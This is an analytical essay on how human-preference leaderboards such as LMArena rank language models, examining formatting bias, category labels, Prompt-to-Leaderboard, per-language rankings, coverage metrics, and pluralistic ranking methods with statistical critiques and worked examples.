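
### Experiments on formatting

In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the more structured version of an answer about 90% of the time, a much higher rate than for padded versions. This is strong evidence that structure itself wins votes, although GPT-4o may have changed more than the layout when it rewrote the answers. The effect is probably larger than in ordinary battles, because two versions of the same answer differ in little else.

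Even if formatting directly affects votes, the effect isn't necessarily a bias, since good formatting can make an answer easier to use. *HoT* (2025) tested this by asking 63 students to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Some students saw the key facts highlighted, and the others saw the same text without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
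| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights saved time, but they made students more willing to accept any answer, especially a wrong one. Accuracy rose 6 points on correct answers and fell 17 points on wrong ones, so highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. With about 30 students in each group, the gain could easily be due to chance, but the loss probably isn't. The same highlighting both helped students and led them into errors, so even a single feature may not be simply a source of bias or a sign of quality.

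Compar:IA could run a similar test on its own voters, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend for voting sites. The site would let both models answer as usual and then, at random, show one answer either as written or with its bold removed. The words would be identical, so any difference in win rate would come from the bold text. With 4,200 decisive votes split evenly between the two versions, the difference would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The test would then detect an effect of 4.3 points, which matches the 19% estimate, about four times in five. Detecting an effect of 2.6 points, which matches the 11% estimate, equally often would take about 11,600 votes.

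If removing the bold formatting didn't change the win rate, its association with winning would have to come from other qualities of the answers. If the win rate fell, a second test like the one with highlights could show whether bold also helps people use the answer. To find out whether bold matters less in longer conversations, the site would also have to randomly assign people to vote after the first answer or after several, instead of letting them choose.

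## Prompt-to-Leaderboard: a ranking for each prompt

On Compar:IA, the same formatting seemed to help answers to some tasks and hurt answers to others. Models' strengths also vary by task, so Arena publishes separate leaderboards for many kinds of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Someone with a specific task would often want a narrower category, but as categories narrow, they soon have too few votes to rank models reliably.

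### How prompts get their labels

Arena defines most categories with a checklist. The creative writing category covers prompts that ask for originality, imagination or emotional expression, so it includes a request for a sarcastic thank-you email but not a plain one. A language model applies the checklist to every prompt. To test the model's labels, Arena has a stronger model label a sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles and compares the two sets.

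For creative writing, the two sets of labels agreed on 96.1% of prompts. The cheaper model found 96.6% of the creative prompts, but a third of the prompts it labelled creative were not, according to the stronger model. Agreement was high mainly because few prompts are creative (these figures imply 7% or 8%). If a model being ranked wins 60% of battles on creative prompts and 48% on the wrongly included ones, its measured win rate in the category is 56%.

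Some categories depend partly on the models' answers, so they have the same problems of interpretation as other response features. Arena's coding classifier checks for code in the answers as well as in the prompt, so a battle can enter the category because one of the models wrote code. Another category excludes every battle in which a model refused to answer.

Categories also overlap. In late 2025, LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* introduced a category for prompts that seem to come from experts, along with 23 occupational fields. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none. About a third of all prompts count as hard under Arena's 2024 criteria, 5.5% count as expert, and 3.8% count as both. Roughly 70% of expert prompts are also in the hard category, so when a model does well in both, the two results are based partly on the same votes.

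Overlap between categories also complicates the statistics. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculated ranges of possible ranks from the 140,000 votes that LMArena released in 2025, but only for the overall ranking, because its method for combining categories works only if they don't overlap. Even with all the votes, only first place was certain. It went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while each of the next seven models had a range of ranks within second to eighth place.

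### Too few votes for narrow topics

Only the eight largest of the 23 occupational fields have their own leaderboards. The expert leaderboard has fewer votes, so its scores are less certain. When that leaderboard launched, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1,501 ± 26 points, ahead of a version of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,484 ± 17. If the errors are independent, the gap is 17 ± 31 points, so either model could be better.

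Small categories also tend to exaggerate differences between models, because random errors push the ratings apart. To check for this, LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and from hard prompts, each with as many votes as the expert category. The top 30 models' ratings spanned an average of 56 points in the samples of all prompts and 66 in those of hard prompts, compared with 84 on expert prompts. Having fewer votes therefore doesn't fully explain the wider spread on expert prompts.

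Finer divisions leave far fewer votes in each subset. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from the same 2025 release into 400 topics, an average of 339 votes per topic. With 53 models, each model appears in about 13 battles per topic, and most pairs of models are never compared within a topic.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Arena would need about a million votes in total to collect the 3,000 to 5,000 required for a separate ranking on SQL, a language for querying databases. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL. (The percentage alone implies 500,000 to 830,000 votes, but some votes are ties.) A ranking for one kind of SQL query would need several times as many. Arena can add narrow categories where it has enough data. In May 2026, for example, it introduced leaderboards for types of web-development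 task after analysing more than 250,000 prompts.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

Frick and colleagues avoid dividing the votes. They train a language model to take a prompt as input and output one Bradley-Terry score for every competitor. If ξ_i(z) is model i's score on prompt z, the predicted chance that i beats j on that prompt is

p_ij(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_i(z) − ξ_j(z))))

The only difference from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is that the scores can change with z. Training uses the prompt, the two competitors and the outcome of each battle. For N votes, it minimises

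loss = −(1/N) × sum of [y ln p_ij(z) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p_ij(z))]

where y is 1 if i won and 0 if j won. This is the average log-loss. If the network had to output the same scores for every prompt, minimising this loss would produce the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking.

The scores for a single prompt are enough to fill a whole win-rate matrix. In this invented example, the network gives A, B and C scores of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2 on an SQL question, and −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 on a request for a poem:

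| Predicted win rate | SQL question | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 33% |
| B against C | 65% | 57% |
| A against C | 77% | 40% |

No one could fill this table by counting votes, because different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. The network has to estimate a prompt's scores from votes on other prompts. Each vote changes weights that the network uses for all prompts, so a vote on one SQL question also affects the network's predictions for similar questions.

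### From one prompt to a topic or a person

To rank models on a topic, Frick and colleagues run the network on a set of prompts about it and combine the predictions. Averaging the scores can give the wrong order. Suppose model A scores 3 higher than model B on a quarter of the prompts and 0.9 lower on the rest. A's average score is 0.075 higher, but its predicted win rate is 95% on the first group and 29% on the second, so B would win 55% of the battles overall.

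The paper instead asks which fixed scores would best fit the votes that the network predicts. It chooses one score s for each model to minimise the average, over prompts and pairs, of

−[p_ij(z) ln q_ij + (1 − p_ij(z)) ln(1 − q_ij)]where q_ij is the win rate that the fixed scores s_i and s_j imply.

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with predicted win rates in place of real votes. Because the loss is linear in the outcome, using the predicted win rate gives the same average loss as simulating many individual votes. The prompts can come from a topic, a company's customers or one person's history, and none needs to have received a vote. A prompt that appears many times in a person's history automatically counts for more.

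A router, which sends each prompt to one of several models, can use the same scores. If cost doesn't matter, the best choice is the model with the highest score on that prompt, because under the Bradley-Terry formula it has the highest predicted win rate against any opponent. If there is a budget, the router chooses the mix of models with the highest expected win rate within it, and may use an expensive model only on prompts where its predicted advantage is large.

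### How well it predicted

The researchers tested the network on 41,507 votes that it had not seen in training. It predicted them better than a single ranking for all prompts did. Its predictions improved with more data and larger networks, following a power law similar to the one for language models.

They also compared its rankings with rankings fitted directly to votes in Arena's categories. Combining predictions for 100 to 250 prompts from a category brought agreement close to the best the method could achieve. A company with a few hundred typical prompts could therefore get a ranking without collecting any votes. But this test was only possible for categories large enough to have a reliable ranking of their own, and the network had presumably been trained on many votes on similar prompts. The test is weaker evidence that the method works for SQL, where it would be most useful.

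A live test in January 2025 provides stronger evidence. Frick and colleagues entered a router in Arena as if it were a single model, and visitors voted on its answers without knowing what it was. It took first place with 1,389 points, against 1,364 for the best single model. A 25-point gap means a win rate of 53.6%. The network must have learned real differences between prompts, because otherwise choosing a model for each prompt would not have beaten using the best model for all of them.

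On LiveBench, a set of questions with objective answers, the router scored 59.3 and the best single model scored 59.2. Training the network on human preference votes brought almost no gain on these questions. LiveBench's prompts also differ from Arena's, which may partly explain the small gain.

Arena later turned the idea into a product, a router called Max. *Introducing Max*, from February 2026, reports that the router, which is based on more than 5 million votes, ranked first overall with 1,500 points and first in all the major categories. A version that also takes speed into account scored 1,495 and began its answers over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Routers go out of date as new models appear, because a network can't sensibly score a model without votes on it. *Multimodal Max* therefore compares Max only with models that were available when Arena last trained it.

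### What is gained and risked by borrowing votes

Statisticians call the use of similar cases to improve an estimate "borrowing strength". An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 SQL battles against B, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. A also wins 58% of 2,000 battles on other database questions, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If win rates on SQL typically differ from those on other database questions by about 3 points, the best estimate for SQL gives the SQL votes a weight of 29% and the others 71%:

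0.29 × 50% + 0.71 × 58% = 55.7%

Its standard error is 2.7 points, about half that of an estimate from the SQL votes alone. An estimate that used only SQL votes would need about 350 of them to be as precise.

But if A's true win rate on SQL is 45%, the borrowed votes hide the reversal and make the estimate look more certain. Borrowing works best when a topic resembles its neighbours, but people ask for a separate ranking because they suspect their topic is different.

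In this example, the analyst decides which topics are similar and how much they usually differ, but in Prompt-to-Leaderboard the network learns both from the votes, and nobody can easily see which votes a particular score depends on. The network also outputs scores without margins of error, so a reader can't tell from them whether it has seen thousands of similar prompts or none. An analyst can check predictions for a group of prompts against new votes, but a single prompt rarely gets enough votes for this.

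### How many differences between categories survive?

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use a much simpler model than a neural network, which allows them to calculate error bars for the ranks. They applied it to ten models in the release of 140,000 votes. That dataset has ten tags for prompts: code, mathematics, creative writing and the seven difficulty criteria. Each model's score is

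ξ_i(x) = b_i + c_i1 x₁ + c_i2 x₂ + … + c_i10 x₁₀

where x₁ is 1 if the prompt has the first tag and 0 if not, and so on. The number b_i is the model's score on a prompt with no tags, and each c is the amount that one tag adds or subtracts. A prompt can have several tags, so the overlap that stopped *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* isn't a problem here.

Ranks need different error bars from scores, since only the differences between scores determine them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues proceed in four steps:

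1. They resample the votes and refit the model many times, which shows how much the estimates vary.
2. For a given set of tags, they calculate the difference between one model's score and each of the nine others', with a standard error.
3. They put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all nine contain the true values at the same time with 95% probability.
4. They count the rivals that are clearly better (the interval lies wholly on the rival's side of zero) and those that are clearly worse.

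If two of the nine rivals are clearly better and three are clearly worse, the model ranks between third and seventh, because the other four could be better or worse.

These are the estimated ranks and 95% intervals for five of the models on prompts that have only one tag:

| | Code | Creativity | Problem-solving | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
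| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 4 (1–8) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Ten tags make 45 pairs of categories, so ten models give 450 comparisons between a model's ranks in two categories. The estimated ranks differ in 371 of these, but the intervals don't overlap in only eight. Seven of the eight involve Grok-4, which did better on creativity and specificity than on problem-solving, for example. The other involves Qwen-Max, which ranked lower on specificity than on code. The paper concludes that rankings "vary substantially across prompt characteristics", but for the other eight models, the intervals overlap for every pair of categories.

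The test is strict because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. A direct test of each model's change between categories would probably find more than eight. The intervals are also based on far fewer than 140,000 votes, since only battles between two of the ten models count. If the votes were spread evenly over all pairs of the 53 models, about 3,200 decisive votes would remain to estimate 99 quantities. The ten models are widely used, so the actual number of votes may be higher.

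Few real prompts have only one tag, so Avelar Menendez and colleagues also estimated ranks for combinations of tags. One of their examples, a request for brand names that combine Lego and CV writing, has three tags. On complex coding prompts, which have six tags, Qwen-Max ranked 2nd (1–3) and Grok-4 ranked 10th (10–10). The order reversed on creative prompts, where Qwen-Max ranked 9th (4–10) and Grok-4 ranked 1st (1–1).

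The estimates for combinations of tags are calculated by adding the effects of the individual tags. Grok-4 is fifth on prompts tagged only as code but last on complex coding, because the formula also adds its poor results for tags such as problem-solving. If two tags have a different effect together than this sum, the estimate is wrong, and the intervals don't account for that error.

A second analysis shows why the intervals are still useful. The researchers used about 55,000 older votes to estimate how five models' ranks change with prompt length. Vicuna-7b was last on short prompts, but the fitted lines put it first on prompts of more than 455 tokens, including some too long for it to process. Its interval at those lengths covers all five ranks. Without that interval, a reader might have chosen Vicuna for long documents.

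### Letting readers set the weights

Arena's overall ranking depends on what its visitors ask. In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, about 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

Jung and colleagues grouped their 400 topics into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall one. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

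Some of the variation must be noise, because a ranking from fewer votes would agree less with the overall one even if the models' strengths were the same in every category. Comparing each category with random samples of the same size, as LMArena did for expert prompts, would show how much of it is noise. Individual win rates also vary by chance. With 53 models and 53 categories, there are 2,809 win rates, and about eight would be more than three standard errors from the model's usual win rate by chance alone. But the largest deviation was more than eight standard errors. In mathematics, minimax-m1 won 138 of 168 decisive battles (82%) and ranked first, despite being 19th overall.

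The researchers propose letting readers choose how much each category counts, and built a website for this. Readers can select categories, exclude irrelevant subtopics and give some categories extra weight. The site then recalculates the ranking and shows example prompts from each category. A model's weighted win rate is the average of its win rates in the chosen categories, weighted by the reader's choices instead of by vote counts.

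Giving a small category a large weight makes the weighted win rate less precise. Suppose a company gives half the weight to a category with 5,000 votes involving a model and half to one with 50. The standard errors are 0.7 and 7.1 percentage points, and the weighted win rate has a standard error of 3.6 points, almost all of it from the small category. For this reason, LMArena used only the eight largest occupational fields when it recalculated its ranking with equal weight for each field. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in that version with 1,450 ± 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 1,445 ± 7.

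Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the website in 45-minute sessions. One had considered Claude Opus the best model and found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they had chosen. Another noticed that a Kimi model had won all its battles in a category, but ignored the result because there were so few battles. The sessions show that people can use such a tool sensibly, but they don't show that it helps people choose a better model. Jung and colleagues also warn that readers may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A company could, for example, choose the weights that put its preferred supplier first.

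### When an answer is simply right or wrong

No choice of weights helps if the votes measure the wrong thing, which Jung and colleagues argue happens when a question has a definite answer. They found 2,773 such questions among Arena's mathematics prompts and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash check both responses to each. They kept the 2,143 battles in which the two checkers agreed.

In 23% of these battles, only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Jung and colleagues don't say whether the other 26% includes ties. Voters' mistakes often involved complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. In 67% of the battles, both answers were correct, but voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

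A simple calculation shows how weakly such votes reward accuracy. Suppose P answers every question correctly and Q gets a fifth of them wrong. When both are right, voters are evenly split, and when only P is right, P wins 74% of the votes. P's overall win rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 74% = 54.8%

which is a lead of only 33 rating points. If voters also like Q's style a little better, so that Q wins 56% of the battles in which both are right, P's win rate falls to 50%. The votes would then rank a model that is wrong a fifth of the time level with one that is never wrong.

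Style seems to decide many of these battles. When both answers were correct and voters still picked a winner, the two explanations had less in common than randomly paired ones. But no single style won, as 50% of the winning answers were notably concise and 48% notably detailed.

Votes and accuracy are still related. Minimax-m1, which ranked first in mathematics by votes, ranked fourth by accuracy. A student may also have good reason to prefer the clearer of two correct answers, even though a test of accuracy would score them the same. Jung and colleagues suggest letting readers choose the measure as well as the weights, so that they could rank models by correctness on mathematics and by votes on writing. Arena's data contain only votes, so someone would first have to check the answers.

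## Arena votes split by language: one ranking or several

Prompt-to-Leaderboard can give every prompt its own ranking. A study from May 2026 proposed a handful of rankings, divided mainly by the language of the prompt, as a compromise between that and a single list. The researchers used the votes Arena released in 2025, which include 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They concluded that the overall Bradley-Terry ranking is misleading because it mixes groups of people who disagree. By their count, five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%.

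Model rankings may well differ by language, since a model can write good English and poor Thai. But most of the study's evidence would look much the same even if voters in every language agreed on the ranking.

### Votes that cancel out

The researchers point out that nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancel out, because each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. They attribute this to differences of opinion between groups.

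Votes cancel even when voters don't divide into groups. Suppose every voter, in every language, has a 64% chance of preferring A's answer to B's. Out of 100 votes, on average, the 36 for B cancel 36 of the 64 for A, so 72% of the votes cancel. In general, if the more popular model wins a share p of the votes, the cancelled share is 2(1 − p). Two thirds of the votes cancel when p is 67%, a fairly clear majority. We can't tell from the cancelled share whether the minority is a separate group or people who happened to get a better answer from B.

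### How close the models are

The study also describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53%. This seems to come from a mistake in converting ratings. The appendix uses the formula

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/400))

but on the Elo scale, the formula has 10 in place of e. The difference is large:

| Gap | Models | With e | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
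| 50 points | – | 53% | 57% |
| 92 points | 1st and 11th | 56% | 63% |
| 268 points | 1st and 50th | 66% | 82% |

The study's other results show that its ratings are on the usual scale, which uses base 10 rather than e in the formula. The researchers report that in about 11% of the votes, the overall ranking gave the winner more than a 70% chance. A 70% chance requires a gap of 147 points with base 10. With e, it would require 339 points, but only 277 points separate the first model from the last.

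Even with e as the base, the first model would beat the 50th, which is 268 points lower, 66% of the time, so the 53% can't apply to the whole top 50. It fits the 53-point gap between first and fifth place. Whether two models are statistically distinguishable also depends on the number of votes. Each model has about 3,400 decisive votes on average, which gives its rating a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the 268-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

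### What coverage measures

The study's main measure is coverage. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. At a threshold of 65%, apparently the one used for the 96% and 21% figures, the winner must be rated at least 108 points above the loser. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one ranking in the set does.

To build such a set, the researchers first fitted 389 rankings, one for each language, language family, task and combination of these that had at least 50 votes. A greedy algorithm then picks the ranking that covers the most votes and keeps adding the one that covers the most remaining votes until the set reaches a target such as 95%. The researchers also used integer programming to look for the smallest set that reaches the target.

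Overconfident rankings can get higher coverage than accurate ones. If A beats B 60% of the time, a ranking that gives A a 60% chance covers none of their votes at the 65% threshold, while one that gives A a 99% chance covers 60% of them. Log-loss is better for the accurate ranking, at 0.67 against 1.85. The overall ranking's coverage is therefore only 21% partly because the models are close and its probabilities reflect that.

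### A confident ranking from 50 votes

The rankings for small groups have much higher coverage, largely because they are based on too few votes. Suppose each vote is drawn as a line between the two models compared. If the lines form no closed loop, some ranking agrees with every vote, whatever the voters chose. When 50 votes fall on random pairs of 52 models, about 42 of the lines can be drawn without closing a loop. A ranking can therefore agree with at least about 42 of the 50 votes (84%), even if people voted by flipping coins.

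The fitted gaps between models also become enormous when there are too few votes. A model that wins its only two battles has no finite Bradley-Terry score unless the software imposes a limit. The study reports that grouping by language makes the spread of ratings two orders of magnitude larger, and presents this as a sign of "very consistent rankings". The overall spread is 277 points, and a hundred times that is 27,700 points, which implies odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one. A fit with too few votes can easily produce odds this extreme, which no plausible difference in taste or ability would explain.

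The researchers give an example of the problem from Italian creative writing. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an Amazon Nova model, but no battles connected the two pairs. The fit still ranked all four models, with Maverick first and o3 second.

The paper then measures each small ranking's coverage on the same votes used to fit it. A fair comparison would use new votes, or at least random groups of the same size. The appendix includes random groups, and their rankings have fewer win probabilities near 0% and 100% than the rankings for combinations of language and task. This would be good evidence for real differences if the random groups were equally small, but the appendix doesn't give their sizes. Larger random groups would produce less extreme probabilities even if language made no difference.

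The study also found that the overall ranking covers votes in some languages better than in others. A line fitted to coverage against number of votes is nearly flat, which the researchers took as evidence that the number of votes doesn't explain the variation. But small samples would scatter the points on both sides of the line without tilting it. The chart includes languages with only 100 votes, where a coverage of about 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

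The same problem may affect rankings for individual people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 active Arena users, and 66 of these rankings (57%) had a correlation below 0.1 with the overall one. The paper concludes that overall rankings hide large differences between people. But even an active user has presumably voted on only a small share of the possible pairs. The rankings diverged less with Elo, which the paper attributes to Bradley-Terry being more sensitive to individual preferences, but Bradley-Terry could equally be more sensitive to chance. Simulating each person's votes from the overall ranking, with the same battles, would show how low the correlations would be if everyone had the same preferences.

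Ranking 52 models separately in each language means estimating 51 parameters per language, and even one parameter can be hard to estimate for a language with little data. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used an AI judge's scores to predict how people would vote on Arena, with one parameter to convert differences in the scores into win probabilities. Fitting that parameter separately for each language made little difference in 10 of 13 languages. In Czech, which had 217 prompts, it raised the average error in the ratings from 81 to 103 points.

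### Why five rankings cover almost everything

At the 50% threshold, a ranking covers a vote if it puts the winner above the loser. Any ranking, even an arbitrary one, and its exact reverse therefore together cover every decisive vote. The study's greedy algorithm needed five rankings to reach 95% coverage, and integer programming needed four, because both methods could choose only from the 389 fitted rankings.

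A ranking and its reverse can also cover every vote at higher thresholds, such as 65% or even 95%. Multiplying all of the ranking's scores by a large number leaves the order unchanged but pushes every win probability towards 0% or 100%.

Five random rankings would cover almost as many votes. A ranking that lists the models in random order with very large gaps has a 50% chance of covering any given vote. The chance that five such rankings all miss a vote is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, so together they cover 96.9%, close to what the study found with its five rankings. The match is partly a coincidence, because the real rankings aren't random and not all of their gaps are large. But the researchers also chose the five from 389 candidates for their coverage of the same votes, an advantage that random rankings lack.

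The rankings that the greedy algorithm chose at the 65% threshold also make it hard to believe that they represent five groups of voters. They come from:

- Thai prompts
- Dutch prompts that call for creativity
- Japanese mathematics prompts
- Arabic coding prompts
- Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge

None of these rankings is for English, which LMArena says is the language of slightly more than half of recent prompts. The method counts an English vote about cooking as covered if the ranking for Arabic coding happens to agree with it. It can't require the same ranking to cover a person's other votes, because the data don't identify voters. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't separate disagreement between people from noise in one person's choices.

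They also used the 389 rankings to choose a set of models instead of a set of rankings. For each vote, they estimated how likely every model was to be at least as good as the winner, giving more weight to rankings that predicted the vote well. At a threshold of 80%, the top six models in the overall ranking covered 21% of the votes. Six models chosen with integer programming covered 39%, and six chosen with the greedy algorithm covered 61%. These estimates depend on the same overfitted rankings, but the idea behind them is sensible, because three of the overall top six were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the others.

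### Evidence from the four largest languages

A better test would use few groups, define them in advance and set some votes aside. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 models from the same Arena release. It used only the four most common languages: English (26,172 votes), Polish (4,842), Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565).

The analysis used a maximal lottery instead of a ranking. A lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen, and it is maximal if no model beats its random pick more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses that model. With the four languages pooled, it chose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

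A robust lottery instead maximises the win rate against the strongest opponent in the worst-served group. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time in English and 40% in Polish. Always choosing A gives a worst-case win rate of 40%. Choosing A or B with equal probability raises it to 45%, because half the time the chosen model faces itself, which counts as a 50% win rate. On the Arena data, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

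Khalaf and colleagues calculated the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. The robust lottery had a higher win rate than the maximal lottery in the worst-served language and a slightly lower win rate in the best-served language. This is some evidence that votes really differ by language, because a pattern that existed only in the first 80% would not have helped on the other 20%.

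However, spreading the choice over several models can also protect against chance errors. The held-out Chinese votes average only about two per pair across 253 pairs of models. If each lottery is judged by its worst opponent in such sparse data, a single model will almost always have some opponent that beat it by luck, while a mixture averages out some of that luck. Repeating the analysis with randomly shuffled language labels would show how much of the improvement remains without language differences.

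The most striking reversals that Khalaf and colleagues list are weak evidence. For example, voters in English preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voters in the other three languages preferred Gemini. But this comparison uses only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. If two models are equally good, English has a one-in-eight chance of differing from all three other languages. Among 253 equally matched pairs, about 32 would show this pattern by luck. Fewer pairs are that close in reality, but finding several reversals in a search through all of them is unsurprising.

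### A test on votes the rankings have not seen

The existing Arena data could settle whether language deserves its own rankings. A suitable test would have four steps:

1. Divide the votes into a training set and a test set, keeping each session together. LMArena assumes that votes in one session generally come from one person discussing one topic, so splitting a session would leak information.
2. Fit one overall ranking and one ranking per language to the training votes.
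3. Predict each test vote with the overall ranking and with the ranking for the prompt's language. The language decides which ranking to use, so nobody can choose the one that happens to agree with the vote.
4. Compare the average log-loss, then repeat everything with random groups of the same sizes as the languages.

If the language rankings predict better and the random ones don't, the differences are real. The test has enough votes to find fairly small differences. If the true win rates in a language typically differ from the overall ones by 5 percentage points, knowing the correct rates would improve the log-loss by about 0.005 per vote. Detecting that improvement four times in five takes about 3,100 test votes, and a fifth of the study's data contains around 8,000 decisive votes in languages other than English.

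For a single language, the main difficulty is estimating the ranking. Fitting k scores to n votes typically worsens the log-loss on new votes by about k/(2n). A separate ranking is worthwhile only if it gains more than it loses:

0.005 > 51/(2n), so n > 5,100

If typical differences were 10 points instead of 5, about 1,300 votes would be enough. With only 23 models, as in the data of Khalaf and colleagues, the number needed for 5-point differences falls to 2,200, and Polish, Russian and Chinese all have more than that. By any of these calculations, 50 votes are far too few for 52 models. Smaller languages could still be ranked by starting with the overall ranking and adjusting it only as far as their own votes justify.

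A successful test would show that rankings differ by language, but not why. People who write in different languages may ask about different topics, so the regression should also include topic. Any difference that remains might reflect how well each model writes the language. The study also suggests a possible connection with research on how language affects reasoning, but researchers should rule out the simpler explanations first.

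### One list that represents several groups

Separate rankings are useful to people who know which group they belong to. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make a single ranking that serves different groups without identifying them first.

Their main example has six models. In the first population, 60% of people rank them A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. Each model therefore gets 60% of the votes against any model later in the alphabet, and Bradley-Terry ranks them from A to F. Someone who tries only the top three will try A, B and C, which 40% of people consider the three worst.

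The second population consists of ten equally large groups with varied rankings. Every pair of models again splits 60 to 40 in the same direction, but each person's favourite is now A, B or C, so the top three suit everyone. The two populations have identical win-rate matrices, so no method that uses only the matrix can tell them apart, however many votes it has. The language study's cancelled votes have the same limitation. Distinguishing the two populations requires several choices from the same person.

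Haghtalab and colleagues define fair representation with a condition called local stability. For the top k models, it requires that

the share of people who prefer some excluded model to all k ≤ 1/k

Everyone in that share must prefer the same excluded model to all k, but it needn't be their overall favourite. A ranking is stable if the condition holds for every k. The researchers measure violations with the stability ratio, which is k times the largest such share. Anything above 1 is a violation. In the first population, 40% prefer F to all of A, B and C, which is more than the permitted third, so the ratio is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Replacing C with F removes the violation.

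The condition protects only fairly large groups. For the top two models, the minimum group size is half of all people, so the condition would allow A and B as the top two even though 40% of people dislike both.

### How the algorithm works

Earlier algorithms for choosing stable sets needed everyone's complete ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues' version asks a sample of people to make a limited number of comparisons each, and chooses the comparisons partly from earlier answers. To select k models, it works in rounds:

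1. It calculates a lottery over possible sets of about k/2 models that would represent people fairly on average, and picks one set from that lottery.
2. It compares each sampled person's favourite in the chosen set with their favourite in other sets drawn from the lottery. People count as satisfied if the chosen set is at least as good for them as about a quarter of the others.
3. It repeats the process for the people who are not yet satisfied, choosing half as many models each time.

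Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining people unsatisfied. Ignoring estimation errors, at most 8/k of all people can be satisfied in the first round and still prefer the same excluded model to every chosen one. For the second round, the limit is 4/k, because there are half as many models but only a quarter as many people. The total is

8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k

This guarantee is 16 times weaker than local stability, and for k up to 16 it holds even if everyone is dissatisfied. To make a complete ranking, one version of the algorithm selects sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them in that order. This makes the guarantee another four times weaker, so it doesn't constrain the top 64 places. A second version adds one model at a time and has no such guarantee.

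The case for the method therefore depends on how well it works in practice. The researchers couldn't run it on Arena's existing votes because it has to choose which comparisons each person makes. In one simulated run, the version with sets of increasing size used 39,080 people, who made a median of 24 comparisons each. The version that adds one model at a time used 74,150 people, who made a median of 5 each. The smaller number of comparisons per person is more realistic on a site where most votes are the first in their session.

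### The simulated voters

To make the simulation resemble Arena, Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 best models and the 20 largest prompt categories from the 2025 release. They treated each category as a group of people whose rankings cluster around the category's Bradley-Terry ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from that Bradley-Terry ranking. People's rankings stay close to their group's at φ = 0.1 and vary widely at φ = 0.9.

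The Bradley-Terry ranking violated stability for the top four and top five models when φ was 0.1, and for the top five when φ was 0.5, but had no violations when φ was 0.9. Both new versions were stable throughout, which is far better than their guarantees.

The details make the violations less worrying. The March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in the two largest categories, which made up 30% of the simulated people, but sixth in the Bradley-Terry ranking. When φ is 0.1, about nine in ten people share their group's favourite, so at least 27% prefer the preview to any other model. That share exceeds the limits for the top four (25%) and the top five (20%), where the violations occurred, but not the limit for the top three (33%).

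These people were still represented by their second choices. In the larger of the two categories, that was the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, and in the other it was ChatGPT-4o, which ranked second. Local stability measures whether people prefer an excluded model, but not by how much, so it treats leaving out a preview version of the leading model the same as choosing a top three that 40% of people dislike.

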